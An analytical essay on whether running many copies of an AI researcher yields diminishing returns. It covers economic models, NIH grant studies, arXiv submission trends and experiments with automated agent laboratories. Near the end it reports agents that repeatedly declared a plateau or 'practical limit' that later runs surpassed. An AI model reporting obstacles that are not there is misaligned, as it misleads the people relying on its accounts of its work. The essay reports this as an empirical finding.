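# Declining quality of marginal research problems as AI researcher numbers grow

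## Copied researchers and the supply of good problems

AI companies increasingly use their own systems to help build the next ones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives examples ranging from finding faster ways to multiply matrices to writing code and running series of experiments. Once a system can do the whole job of a researcher, a company can run as many copies of it as its computers allow, each working on its own task. The copies have the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, and so the same ability.

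A workforce of copied AI researchers could grow far faster than any human one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts growth in the world's research effort at under 5 percent a year, and estimates that the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. How much progress this labour produces depends on what each additional copy contributes. A human workforce that expands quickly tends to take in weaker researchers. Copying avoids that drop in ability but doesn't create more good problems, so the last copies may get poorer problems than the first, or repeat work already under way.

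### Cloning Ava

Two people argued the point in the comments under an Effective Altruism Forum post announcing a paper, *Rebooting the Singularity*. *Rebooting the Singularity* defends the hypothesis that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, wrote it with the forum user cdkg, almost certainly the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, whose initials match the username. Their critic is probably the pseudonymous writer titotal. cdkg thanks the critic for work on AI 2027, a forecast of fast AI progress built around a short story, and titotal (2025) had already published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

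The dispute began over γ (gamma), a parameter that links the number of AI researchers to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Davidson and cdkg set γ to 1 by default, so doubling effective compute doubles the number of researchers. The critic thought this value was far too high, citing OpenAI results in which each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying computing power. The critic also argued that a second AI system is a clone of the first, while two human hires bring different ideas, training and backgrounds.

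The accuracy results were irrelevant, cdkg argued, because they concern the effect of more computing on a single task, while copies of a researcher would work on several tasks in parallel. In answer to the complaint about clones, cdkg imagined a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher at a top laboratory, any number of times, and compared the total research effort, weighted by quality, of n copies of Ava with that of n additional engineers. The copies would arrive without new ideas, training or background, but they could retrain and think of new things, as engineers do all the time. Hiring, meanwhile, is "sampling without replacement from a fixed pool of talent" because the laboratory cannot hire the same good engineer twice, so the more it hires, the further the recruits fall below Ava on average. While conceding that γ = 1 is not a conceptual truth, cdkg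 was confident that γ is close to 1 for any AI system with the mental flexibility of a human researcher.

The critic agreed that a couple of extra Avas would probably raise output roughly in proportion, but argued that returns would diminish with further copies. A large software company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory", brittle and with all her biases entrenched. In the critic's reading of the history of science, progress seldom comes from a lone genius and more often from collaboration and fierce disagreement among different personalities. The critic also doubted that the number of tasks done is the right measure of research, and asked whether five instances of ChatGPT, set to generate ideas for a project, would produce final ideas five times as good. The critic's underlying suspicion was that cdkg was picturing a little person inside the computer, when real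 AI systems may turn out to have quite different strengths and weaknesses from people.

Diminishing returns would threaten even an Ava with no blind spots, for a reason given in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026). A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least do the same things twice and produce twice the goods. A research project that doubles its inputs can also do the same work twice, but a second description of an algorithm is worth almost nothing because any number of people can use the first. Identical copies who all pick the obvious next experiment duplicate each other's work in this way. Extra researchers speed up progress only to the extent that somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks, have them done in parallel, and combine the results.

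Neither side of the exchange fully answered the other. In comparing copies with hires, cdkg makes a good case that a thousand Avas would outperform a thousand recruits, but gives no reason to think they would achieve a thousand times what one Ava does. The critic's ChatGPT example is also weak because it puts five instances on one task, a case cdkg had already set aside. A sensible laboratory would give them different tasks. The main question is whether there are enough different tasks worth assigning, and nobody in the thread answered it.

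### Talent dilution and project dilution

The exchange conflates two reasons why adding researchers can produce less than expected. Talent dilution is the fall in average ability as a growing workforce takes in less able researchers. Project dilution is the fall in the value of the work given to the last researcher added, with ability held constant. The marginal problem is whatever that last researcher works on, whether a whole problem or a share of one. A laboratory staffed entirely by copies of Ava may have a great deal of project dilution even though it has no talent dilution.

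Talent dilution among human researchers is large, on the best available estimate. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, conclude that the average ability of researchers in the United States fell by about 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. They infer ability from earnings, using a model in which people choose whether to go to college and then whether to enter research. Much of the evidence comes from people who change jobs. Those who left research for other work had earned less than the researchers who stayed, which in the model can happen only if people who only just choose research are less able than the average researcher. Most of the fall came from the expansion of college education, which widened the pool of potential researchers.

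Over the same period, the share of the labour force in research roughly tripled. Three times the share at 51 percent of the ability gives about one and a half times the effective research labour, relative to the size of the workforce, so talent dilution cancelled most of the apparent expansion. The exact figure should be treated with some caution because pay is an imperfect guide to research ability. Direct data on researchers' pay also begin only in 1992, so for earlier decades Ekerdt and Wu rely more heavily on an assumption about how ability is distributed. They also cite supporting evidence from Denmark, where the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when the country expanded its doctoral programmes after 2002.

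cdkg is right that as companies hire more human researchers, they have to draw on less talented people. Copies of one model avoid this problem, unless a company short of chips adds smaller, cheaper models to its workforce. Copies still face project dilution, in which additional researchers work on less valuable problems, but we can't determine how large that effect is from human researchers' earnings.

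### Returns at one moment and returns over time

Economists describe the link between research and progress with an idea production function, a formula that relates the rate of technological progress to the number of researchers and the level of technology already reached:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI it can stand for the efficiency of algorithms, or how much useful work a given amount of computing yields. S is the number of researchers working at one time, and α (alpha) is a constant for research productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), the parallel elasticity, is the percentage rise in the rate of progress when S rises by one percent. The exponent β (beta), the difficulty exponent, sets how fast the effort needed for a given percentage gain rises as the technology advances. The function goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995. Ord writes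 it as Ȧ = δL^λA^(1−β), where Ȧ is the absolute change in A per unit of time. Dividing both sides by A, and writing α for δ and S for L, gives the version above.

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers. A laboratory that went from 100 copies to 10,000 would then progress ten times as fast, and the average contribution per copy would fall to a tenth of what it was. Differentiating the formula with respect to S shows that an additional researcher adds λ times the average contribution, so copy number 10,000 adds half of that tenth, or a twentieth of what the average copy added when there were 100. Since all the copies are equally able, the entire fall is due to project dilution.

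The other exponent, β, has its effect over time, as A grows. If β is 1 and the number of researchers is constant, each doubling of A halves the growth rate. To keep the growth rate steady, S^λ has to double, which takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1 and four times as many if λ is 0.5. In general, keeping growth steady requires 2^(β/λ) times as many researchers for each doubling of A.

A growing research effort usually suffers both falls in productivity per researcher together, so they are easy to confuse. Removing half the researchers would help distinguish them. If the fall came from a λ below 1, the remaining researchers would become more productive at once, because they would no longer get in each other's way and could keep the better problems. But their productivity would not recover if the fall came from a β above 0, because earlier research would already have used the easy ideas.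 Trammell makes the related point that any experiment on growing teams of AI agents must separate the returns to parallel effort from the increasing difficulty of sustained progress.

Talent dilution can bias estimates of either exponent. An economist who counts researchers without adjusting for their falling ability will attribute the disappointing results to something else. In Ekerdt and Wu's function, which weights researchers by ability and sets λ to 1, long-run growth equals the growth of the labour force divided by β. Correcting for the decline in ability raises predicted long-run growth by a factor of 1.85, which implies a β about 46 percent lower than the uncorrected one. Nearly half of the apparent increase in the difficulty of finding ideas therefore came from the difficulty of finding able researchers. This is a reason to take seriously the complaint, made by the critic in the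 Ava thread, that Davidson and cdkg borrowed β from human research. But the correction favours Davidson and cdkg, because a β estimated from human headcounts may be too pessimistic for copies.

The formula also makes the Ava dispute look less like a contradiction. The parameter γ concerns S, the quality-weighted effort that a given amount of effective compute supplies, while groupthink and repeated work concern λ, what that effort achieves. A γ of 1 is compatible with a λ well below 1, so cdkg could be right about γ and the critic about λ. Strictly, the critic's view does not fit a constant λ, because output that rises in proportion for the first few copies and then flattens has an elasticity that starts near 1 and later falls. Trammell rejects a constant λ for similar reasons, arguing that only a finite number of researchers can usefully work at once.

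These two exponents matter a great deal once AI systems do the research. The number of copies a company can run is then its computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, A. Ord substitutes this product for the number of researchers, and the growth rate becomes α · C^λ · A^(λ−β). At constant computing power, growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar condition for a whole economy, in which growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback from better technology and higher output outweighs the diminishing returns to ideas. Severe enough project dilution could therefore affect whether AI progress speeds up or slows down, as well as waste some computing.

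### What copies have in common

Unlike human recruits, new copies of an AI researcher can start out familiar with the work and with one another. Trammell notes that they can begin with identical weights and identical contexts (the text and data in front of a model as it works). They can also share code, experiment logs and machine-readable results without years of education or onboarding. A new copy can start with the previous night's failed experiments in its context, which ought to reduce repeated work. Trammell expects the change from human to machine researchers to bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together productively.

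For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a scenario much like Ava's, in which 30 copies replace each employee and every copy thinks 30 times as fast as a human. One of them saw the same advantage and expected large gains from better coordination, partly because the copies might share weights and partly because human companies lose so much when executives can't keep up with information and teams pursue their own ends. But the same researcher suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments that go ahead however well or badly the company is organised.

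Taken together, the five interviewees guessed that a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. Most of them said the main constraint was the running time of experiments, which is different from a shortage of good problems. A copy with an excellent idea but no chips to test it on is idle because it lacks equipment. The two constraints are hard to tell apart from outside, because under either one the last copy adds little. The estimate is also weak evidence, since it comes from only five people, all recruited through the interviewers' own contacts.

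Copies with the same weights also share weaknesses. A mistaken assumption in one is likely to be in all of them, whereas a colleague with different training might have caught it. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and Niels Bohr, who argued with him about it. Sharing logs doesn't solve this problem, because copies that read the same log may well draw the same wrong conclusion from it. Teams of AI researchers are currently much less varied than human ones, but neural networks are far easier to alter than brains, and Trammell expects that further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human teams.

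### Five mechanisms

The severity of project dilution depends on several mechanisms that can act separately. Ranking is the simplest. Researchers who can tell good problems from poor ones take the best first, so each additional copy starts further down the list. Duplication, which economists call "stepping on toes", occurs when two or more copies do overlapping work and only one result adds value. Depletion, or "fishing out", occurs when past research uses up the easier ideas. Renewal adds to the supply of good problems, because solved problems open new ones and stronger models can solve problems that earlier models could not. Allocation is the division of copies and computing power among problems, and a bad division can put thousands of copies on a few fashionable questions while neglecting good ones. Ranking, duplication and allocation act mainly through λ, at a single moment, whereas over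 time depletion makes progress harder and renewal makes it easier.

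## Working down a ranked list of problems

Suppose a laboratory has a list of M research problems and knows what solving each would be worth. It also has N copies of an AI researcher, and gives each copy one problem. It does best by assigning the N most valuable problems. The marginal problem is then the Nth most valuable, and its value falls as N rises, even if no copy repeats another's work and no earlier research has used up the easy ideas.

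How fast the value of the marginal problem falls depends on how unequal the problems are. If all M problems were worth the same, every copy would contribute equally until the list ran out. If a few were worth far more than the rest, the first copies would take those and later copies would work on much less valuable ones. When N copies take the N most valuable problems, the marginal problem's value is the level that a fraction N/M of all problems exceed.

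If a problem's value is the progress that solving it adds, and every problem takes the same time, then the rate of progress is the total value of the problems being worked on. In the idea production function, an additional researcher adds λ times the average contribution, so λ equals the value of the marginal problem divided by the average value.

### Two worked cases

An exponential distribution describes a list with many problems of little value and a few of great value. If the mean value is 1, the share of problems worth more than v is e^(−v). Setting that share equal to N/M and solving for v gives the value of the marginal problem:

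marginal value = ln(M/N)

Adding up the values from the first problem to the Nth gives the total:

total value = N · (1 + ln(M/N))

With 10,000 problems on the list, the results are as follows.

| Copies (N) | Marginal problem | Average per copy | Total value | λ at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 560 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3,300 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0 |

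Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the total by almost six, but increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by only three. Copies 1,001 to 10,000 contribute about 0.74 each, compared with 5.6 each for the first 100. Copy 10,001 contributes nothing because no problems are left on the list.

λ also changes along the way. It starts at around 0.9 for the first few copies and falls to zero, much as the critic in the Ava thread expected. Only the ratio of copies to problems matters, so a longer list postpones the fall, and a list that grew as fast as the number of copies would prevent it altogether.

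A constant λ requires a different list. In a Pareto distribution no problem is worth less than some minimum m, and the share of problems worth more than v is (m/v)^a. The exponent a sets how quickly very valuable problems become rare. The same steps as before give:

marginal value = m · (M/N)^(1/a)

total value ∝ N^(1 − 1/a)

The total is finite on average only if a is greater than 1. λ is now 1 − 1/a for any number of copies, until the list runs out. If a is 4, λ is 0.75 and each tenfold increase in copies multiplies the total by 5.6, compared with 3.2 if a is 2 and λ is 0.5. Anyone who uses a constant λ below 1 in the idea production function and attributes it only to ranking is assuming a list of this kind.

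When a is smaller, a few exceptional problems hold more of the total value. The best 1 percent of problems hold about 3 percent of the value when a is 4, and 10 percent when a is 2. Project dilution is therefore greater in a field with a few exceptional problems than in a field with many middling ones. If most AI progress comes from a few exceptional experiments, as one of Forethought's interviewees suspected, and laboratories can recognise them in advance, ranking alone could lower λ well below 0.75.

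The model adds up values as if the problems were independent, but two ways of speeding up the same code may overlap, and a new training method may be useless until someone builds the software to run it. Overlap makes the last copies worth less than the formulas imply, while problems that help one another make them worth more. The model also ignores the computing power that experiments need. A laboratory short of chips would rank problems by value per unit of computing power, which could put a modest idea that needs little of it above a brilliant one that needs a lot. The model allows only one copy per problem, although a second attempt at the best problem may be worth more than a first attempt at the thousandth. It also treats the value of every problem as known before anyone has worked on it, but no laboratory knows these values in advance.

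### Ranking errors

Dropping that last assumption changes the picture considerably. Suppose each problem has a true value and a score, the laboratory's estimate of that value. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is ρ (rho). A ρ of 1 means a perfect ranking, and a ρ of 0 means that the scores are useless. The laboratory takes problems in order of score down to some cutoff. The expected true value of the marginal problem is then:

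expected marginal value = ρ · (cutoff score)

Taking the top 1 percent of the list puts the cutoff at 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and taking the top 10 percent lowers it to 1.28. With a perfect ranking, the value of the marginal problem falls by the same amount. If the correlation ρ between score and true value is 0.5, it falls only half as far, from 1.16 to 0.64, because problems near the top are on average less valuable than their scores suggest and some of the best problems are further down.

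With a useless ranking, the expected value of the marginal problem doesn't fall, because every problem the laboratory picks has the same expected value, the average for the list. In the exponential case, 100 copies produce about 100 units of value and 1,000 copies produce 1,000, compared with 560 and 3,300 under a perfect ranking. λ is 1 throughout, but the laboratory produces less than it would with a perfect ranking until it has enough copies to work through the whole list.

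A λ close to 1 may therefore mean that good problems are plentiful or, less encouragingly, that nobody can tell which ones are good. Research taste, the skill of choosing which problems to pursue, raises the output of a workforce of any given size, as long as there are more problems than copies, but it also makes the returns to additional copies fall faster. The experiments discussed later address how well AI systems rank research proposals.

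### Grants that missed the cut

Research funders often score proposals, fund them in order of score and stop when the money runs out. In 2009 the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a stimulus package passed during the recession, gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, $10.4 billion to spend within two years, on top of an annual budget of $25–30 billion. The NIH used some of it to fund proposals that reviewers had judged worthwhile but that fell below the payline, the score at which the regular budget runs out. Nearly all the applicants had written their proposals without knowing about the extra money, so the stimulus paid for the next projects on the list without changing what was on it.

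Park, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Project selection in NIH*, compared 2,790 of these stimulus projects with 9,866 regular projects that had answered the same calls for proposals. They measured a project's impact by the citations of its most-cited paper. Stimulus projects had 9.9 percent fewer citations than regular ones, and 13.8 percent fewer per dollar. About 7 percent of regular projects with publications produced a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, and stimulus projects were 2.2 percentage points less likely to do so, a drop of nearly a third. Stimulus projects were no more likely to publish nothing at all, so the shortfall was mostly in outstanding successes.

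These numbers, taken at face value, give a rough estimate of λ. The stimulus increased the number of projects in the sample by 28 percent. If total output rises as N^λ, and the added projects each earn 9.9 percent fewer citations than the original ones, λ is about 0.9. Counting only the top papers lowers the estimate to about 0.7. The lower estimate is more relevant if a field advances mainly through its best results.

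Both figures depend on the stimulus projects being worse as projects, which is uncertain. Most of the gap came from R01 grants, the NIH's standard award for projects that researchers propose. It almost disappeared when Park and colleagues controlled for characteristics such as team size, the team's recent grants and its institution's funding record. Larger teams produced more-cited work, and stimulus projects had smaller teams. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the resources and people behind a project, which would not differ among copies of one model. Timing is less likely to explain the gap. Stimulus projects tended to start later, leaving less time for papers and citations, but the gap was if anything larger among projects that started in the same five months.

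*Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) found no clear gap in citations per dollar between regular and stimulus-funded grants at a single institute. The study covered new R01 grants awarded in 2009 by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH. The institute funded 458 of them because they met its payline and 165 only because of the stimulus. After adjusting citations for subject, type of article and year of publication, the researchers found that the median stimulus grant scored 2.15 per million dollars spent and the median regular grant 2.03. A difference this small could easily arise by chance, and accounting for other differences between the grants didn't change the result.

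This is weaker evidence against a decline than it first appears. The stimulus grants were much smaller, with a median of $1.03 million over 3.0 years, against $1.87 million over 4.9 years for regular grants. If the first million dollars of a project buys more than the second, a comparison per dollar favours small grants. Per grant, the stimulus projects produced about 6.0 papers and the regular ones about 8.5. Results also varied widely within both groups. The middle half of stimulus grants ranged from 0.73 to 4.68 on the same scale. With only 165 stimulus grants, Danthi and colleagues could easily have missed a gap as large as the one Park and colleagues found among more than 12,000 projects. Gowder describes an even smaller comparison of NIH awards to small businesses, in which 479 regular awardees did about as well as 19 stimulus-funded ones, or slightly better, but 19 awards are too few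 to settle much.

Park and colleagues' larger sample deserves more weight, but the citation shortfall they observed, 10 to 14 percent, is still small compared with what perfect ranking would produce in the exponential case. About 17 percent of new proposals won NIH funding in 2009 and 2010. If reviewers had ranked an exponential list perfectly and funded the top 17 percent, then expanding the number of funded projects by 28 percent would have added projects worth about 40 percent less than the average one already funded.

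The more likely explanation is that reviewers could foresee only a small part of the differences between projects. Projects could instead be more alike than the exponential distribution implies, but the citation counts make this unlikely. Regular projects averaged 25 citations for their best paper, with a standard deviation of 40. In an exponential distribution the mean and standard deviation would be equal, so results were more unequal than in the worked case.

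### What review scores predict

The percentile scores that the NIH assigns to grant applications provide evidence on how well reviewers rank them. Each score ranks an application among those that the same committee reviewed, with zero as the best score. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) examined 102,740 R01 grants with scores of 20 or better, the range in which most modern funding decisions fall. Scores accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. Given one grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 percent produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH might do as well by choosing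 the top fifth of applications and holding a lottery among them.

Their data came from two economists who had reached a much more favourable conclusion after studying 137,215 R01 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, including some with scores worse than 20. Grants with scores about ten percentile points worse had 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer papers and 22 percent fewer papers in the top 0.1 percent by citations. These estimates compare grants reviewed by the same committee in the same year and control for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution, so they come closer than the stimulus comparison to isolating the quality of the project.

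The two results are compatible. Fang and colleagues asked whether a score can identify the better of two individual grants, and mostly it can't. The average grant in the economists' data earned 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a difference of 15 percent, or about 44 citations, is small compared with the variation between grants. But the value of the marginal problem is an average over many possible outcomes, so a laboratory that adds a thousand copies will notice a 15 percent decline in that average even though no single comparison reveals it.

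The low correlation that Fang and colleagues found also understates how much reviewers know, because it covers only applications that reviewers had already placed in the top fifth. If scores and results both followed normal distributions, a correlation of 0.09 within the top fifth would correspond to one of about 0.19 over all applications. Citations are too skewed for this figure to be exact, but it suggests a low but nonzero ρ. With a ρ of 0.19, the expected value of the marginal project would fall from 0.44 standard deviations above the mean at the top 1 percent of the list to 0.16 at the top 20 percent.

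In both analyses, most of the decline is also near the very top. Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, while scores between 3 and 20 hardly distinguished one grant from another. The economists found that the expected number of top-0.1-percent papers per grant fell by 0.05 between scores of 0 and 10, but by only 0.0004 between 20 and 30. This could happen even if reviewers judge middling proposals as well as they judge the best ones, because on a bell curve, one step in percentile rank covers more than six times as much difference in quality at the 1st percentile as at the 10th.

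*Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, a study meant to explain the conflicting findings on review scores, supports the same conclusion. Among 6,873 new heart-institute grants awarded between 1980 and 2011, it found a modest association between better rankings and better results, measured by articles in the top 10 percent by citations for their topic, type and year.

If AI laboratories choose problems about as well as NIH reviewers do, ranking alone would make returns fall steeply over the first few percent of the list and slowly after that. The comparison is loose, because citations are a poor measure of scientific value and medical proposals differ from model-training experiments, many of which give an answer within days. Fast answers may make AI problems easier to rank, which would both raise output and make returns fall more steeply down the list.

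### Thin papers

Human researchers with AI tools may already be working further down the list. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review), limited each author to two new papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced the limit as a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle authors who use advanced AI. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, quotes arXiv complaining of a growing number of "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose after the cap, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

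One explanation, based on the ranked-list model, is that when AI reduces the work needed to produce a paper, researchers take on problems that weren't worth the effort before, so the marginal paper contributes less.

But arXiv's figures count papers and don't measure the value of the problems behind them. Many authors may be splitting one study into several articles. arXiv also complains of these "salami" papers, each of which is worth less even if the study was as good as ever. The people submitting may have changed as well. Gault quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, saying that a relatively small proportion of authors submit a large number of low-quality papers. These authors may be less able, or may care more about the length of their publication lists than about the problems. A laboratory that assigns problems to copies of one model has no reason to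 reward them for the number of papers they write.

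## Repeated attempts and copies that think alike

In the ranked-list model, each problem went to one copy, but a laboratory with spare copies can put several on the same problem. A second copy is wasted if the first will almost certainly solve the problem, because the laboratory needs only one solution. A second copy is more useful when the first will probably fail, but only if it can succeed where the first fails, and copies with the same weights may well fail together.

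### Independent attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, whatever happens to the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.1 of solving a problem, a laboratory that makes twenty attempts solves it about 88 percent of the time. Each further attempt still adds less than the one before, because attempt number n matters only if every earlier one failed. It adds p · (1 − p)^(n−1) to the chance of success, which is 10 percentage points for the first attempt and 1.4 for the twentieth.

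Whether a copy should repeat an earlier attempt depends on what else it could work on. On the exponential list of 10,000 problems, the best problem is worth about 9.2 and the thousandth 2.3. If an attempt at either has a 90% chance of success, a second attempt at the best problem rarely matters, and the copy does more good on the thousandth. If the chance is 10%, each of the first fourteen attempts at the best problem adds more, on average, than a first attempt at the thousandth. A laboratory facing hard problems should therefore repeat many attempts, and counting every repeat as duplication exaggerates project dilution.

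Running attempts simultaneously takes more attempts than running them in turn. A laboratory that ran one copy at a time, stopping at the first success or after twenty failures, would also solve the problem 88 percent of the time, but would need only 8.8 attempts on average. Running all twenty copies at once uses about eleven more attempts, but finishes in the time that one takes.

### A shared blind spot

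All of this assumes that one copy's failure has no connection with another's. Suppose instead that a model can see the path to a solution on only 20 percent of problems. On those, each attempt succeeds half the time, and on the rest every attempt fails. The 20 percent is the model's reach, the share of problems it is able to solve at all. Writing r for reach and q for the chance of success per attempt within it gives:

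chance of success = r · (1 − (1 − q)^n)

One attempt at a problem picked at random still succeeds 10 percent of the time, exactly as before. Further attempts do much less.

| Attempts | Independent | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |
| 20 | 88% | 20% |

A laboratory could easily overlook the difference, because one attempt in ten succeeds in both cases. With 20 attempts at each of 100 problems, it would record about 200 successes either way. Those successes would cover 88 problems if the attempts are independent, but only 20 problems, each solved about ten times, if the copies share the blind spot.

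Failures are also more informative when copies share a blind spot. After five failures on one problem, a sixth attempt still has a 10 percent chance of success if attempts are independent. With a shared blind spot, the chance is 0.4 percent, because five failures make it very likely that the model can't solve the problem however often it tries. The laboratory should then move its copies to other problems or try a different model. If a second model could also solve 20 percent of problems, and its blind spots were independent of the first model's, the ceiling would rise to 36 percent. Ten attempts from each model would then solve more problems than twenty from either one.

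Real blind spots are surely less absolute. A model probably has a small chance of solving many of the problems it usually fails, so its success rate would rise slowly with more attempts instead of stopping at 20 percent. It would take experiments to find out how slowly.

### One laboratory and three

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, made an early measurement of the returns to parallel research. They built automated laboratories in which language-model agents read papers, ran experiments and wrote up the results. Each laboratory had to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. Without help, the model solved 70.2 percent of the problems.

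One laboratory writing 40 papers in sequence raised this to 78.2 percent, for $92. Three identical laboratories worked at the same time and read one another's papers on a shared server. They wrote 120 papers for about $280, and their best method reached 79.8 percent. Tripling the number of papers thus increased the improvement by a fifth, from 8.0 percentage points to 9.6.

Even that fifth is uncertain. The gap between 78.2 and 79.8 percent is eight questions, and luck is more likely to have raised the highest of 120 scores on one test than the highest of 40. Averages are a better guide. The three parallel laboratories averaged 78.7 percent, while the original sequential run and three later ones averaged 77.6. By that measure, the parallel laboratories improved on the starting point by about 15 percent more than the sequential runs did.

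The early part of the experiment, by contrast, showed no sign of waste. The parallel laboratories reached 76.2 percent after seven papers, and the single laboratory after 23. If the seven is a count per laboratory, as it appears to be, the three had written about 21 papers in total, slightly fewer than the single laboratory needed, and reached that level about three times as fast. After that, about 99 more papers added only 3.6 points.

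Part of this slowdown was duplication. Schmidgall and Moor report that the laboratories, which no one coordinated, sometimes ran overlapping experiments. But prompting can improve a small model only so far, and three laboratories would get near that limit sooner than one. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Access to earlier results did matter a great deal. When the researchers stopped a laboratory from reading its own earlier papers, its accuracy stalled at 73.8 percent.

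### Why agents stall

Two studies from October 2026 used stronger models and gave four agents the same total budget as one agent. In both studies, an agent edits a program, receives a score, and edits again, sometimes for days.

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) started eight runs of the same agent on the same programming problem. The final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and the weaker runs did not catch up even with much more computing. To find out why, the researchers had a language model judge which of the submitted programs took similar approaches, and used its answers to map the programs. The eight runs had settled in five separate regions of the map, which the researchers call "idea basins". Each run then spent most of its budget refining an approach it had found early.

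Copies with identical weights can do quite different work, because small chance differences at the start send them in different directions. A laboratory full of copies may therefore not all make the same move, and repeating an attempt has some value in case one run gets stuck on a poor approach.

Repeated attempts helped only a little when they had to share the budget of a single run. Across 13 tasks scored on a common scale from 0 to 1, the best of four runs with a quarter of the budget each averaged 0.54, compared with 0.47 for one run with the whole budget. The single long run did better on a code-breaking task, presumably because persistence mattered more than variety there.

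Cai and colleagues also tested when repeated runs differ most. They gave three small open models logic puzzles of various sizes, in which the goal was to satisfy as many conditions as possible at once. Runs did equally well on easy puzzles and equally badly on hopeless ones. They differed most when a model achieved about half of what a strong conventional solver could. Another attempt therefore guards against a bad run only on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. Cai and colleagues expect the variation to survive in stronger models, because people will give those models harder problems. That seems right for problems near the edge of a model's ability, but a company with a million copies may also have to assign some of them to problems well beyond it.

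The other study, *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), compared one agent with four on four tasks. Four agents working separately did 21 percent better on average on a programming-contest problem. When speeding up a program for a simulated processor, they cut the running time by 14 percent more. They did no better at improving the training of a small language model. Cai and colleagues used the same contest problem with a different model and budget, and found four short runs slightly worse than one long one. But scores varied so much between runs that the disagreement may be due to chance.

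In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the four agents also slowed down, and their best score on the contest problem rose by only 1.2 percent over the second half of the budget. They slowed because they became more cautious as the record of their own attempts grew, not because they had run out of good ideas. In teams whose members could see one another's programs, a typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and the reasoning behind it fell to a quarter of its original length. Single agents on the processor task produced nothing in 532 of 763 turns, which used two-thirds of the money, and they nearly always ended those turns by saying they had reached a plateau. One agent said at 1,710 processor cycles that it had reached the practical limit, but it later got down to 1,644, and a team of four reached 1,077.

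Tan and colleagues' remedy was to throw away everything except the best program so far and start fresh agents from it. They tested this on agents that had already stalled on the contest problem:

| Setup | Gain from continuing | Gain from restarting |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Four agents sharing programs | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Restarting also cost little more than half as much, because the fresh agents had less text to reread at every step. Cai and colleagues use a less drastic method that keeps all the files but wipes the conversation, launches four fresh copies and continues with whichever does best. This scored 0.78, compared with 0.47 for a single run. Wiping the conversation alone achieved less than half of the improvement, and so did launching extra copies alone.

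A laboratory whose agents stall should therefore not conclude that it has used up the good ideas, since the agents' own history may account for some of the apparent depletion. Trammell pointed out that a new copy has the advantage of starting with the previous night's failures in its context, but in these experiments such a record made agents timid. Yet the automated laboratories of 2025 did much better when they could read earlier papers, and the agents in the contest problem gained most from restarting when they could copy from one another. Perhaps it is more useful to pass on a finished result without the long record of failed attempts to improve it. This worked for one of Tan and colleagues' teams, in which a fresh agent tried a bold rewrite of the processor program, failed to improve it in two attempts, then borrowed a trick from another agent's program and made the largest advance of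 the round.

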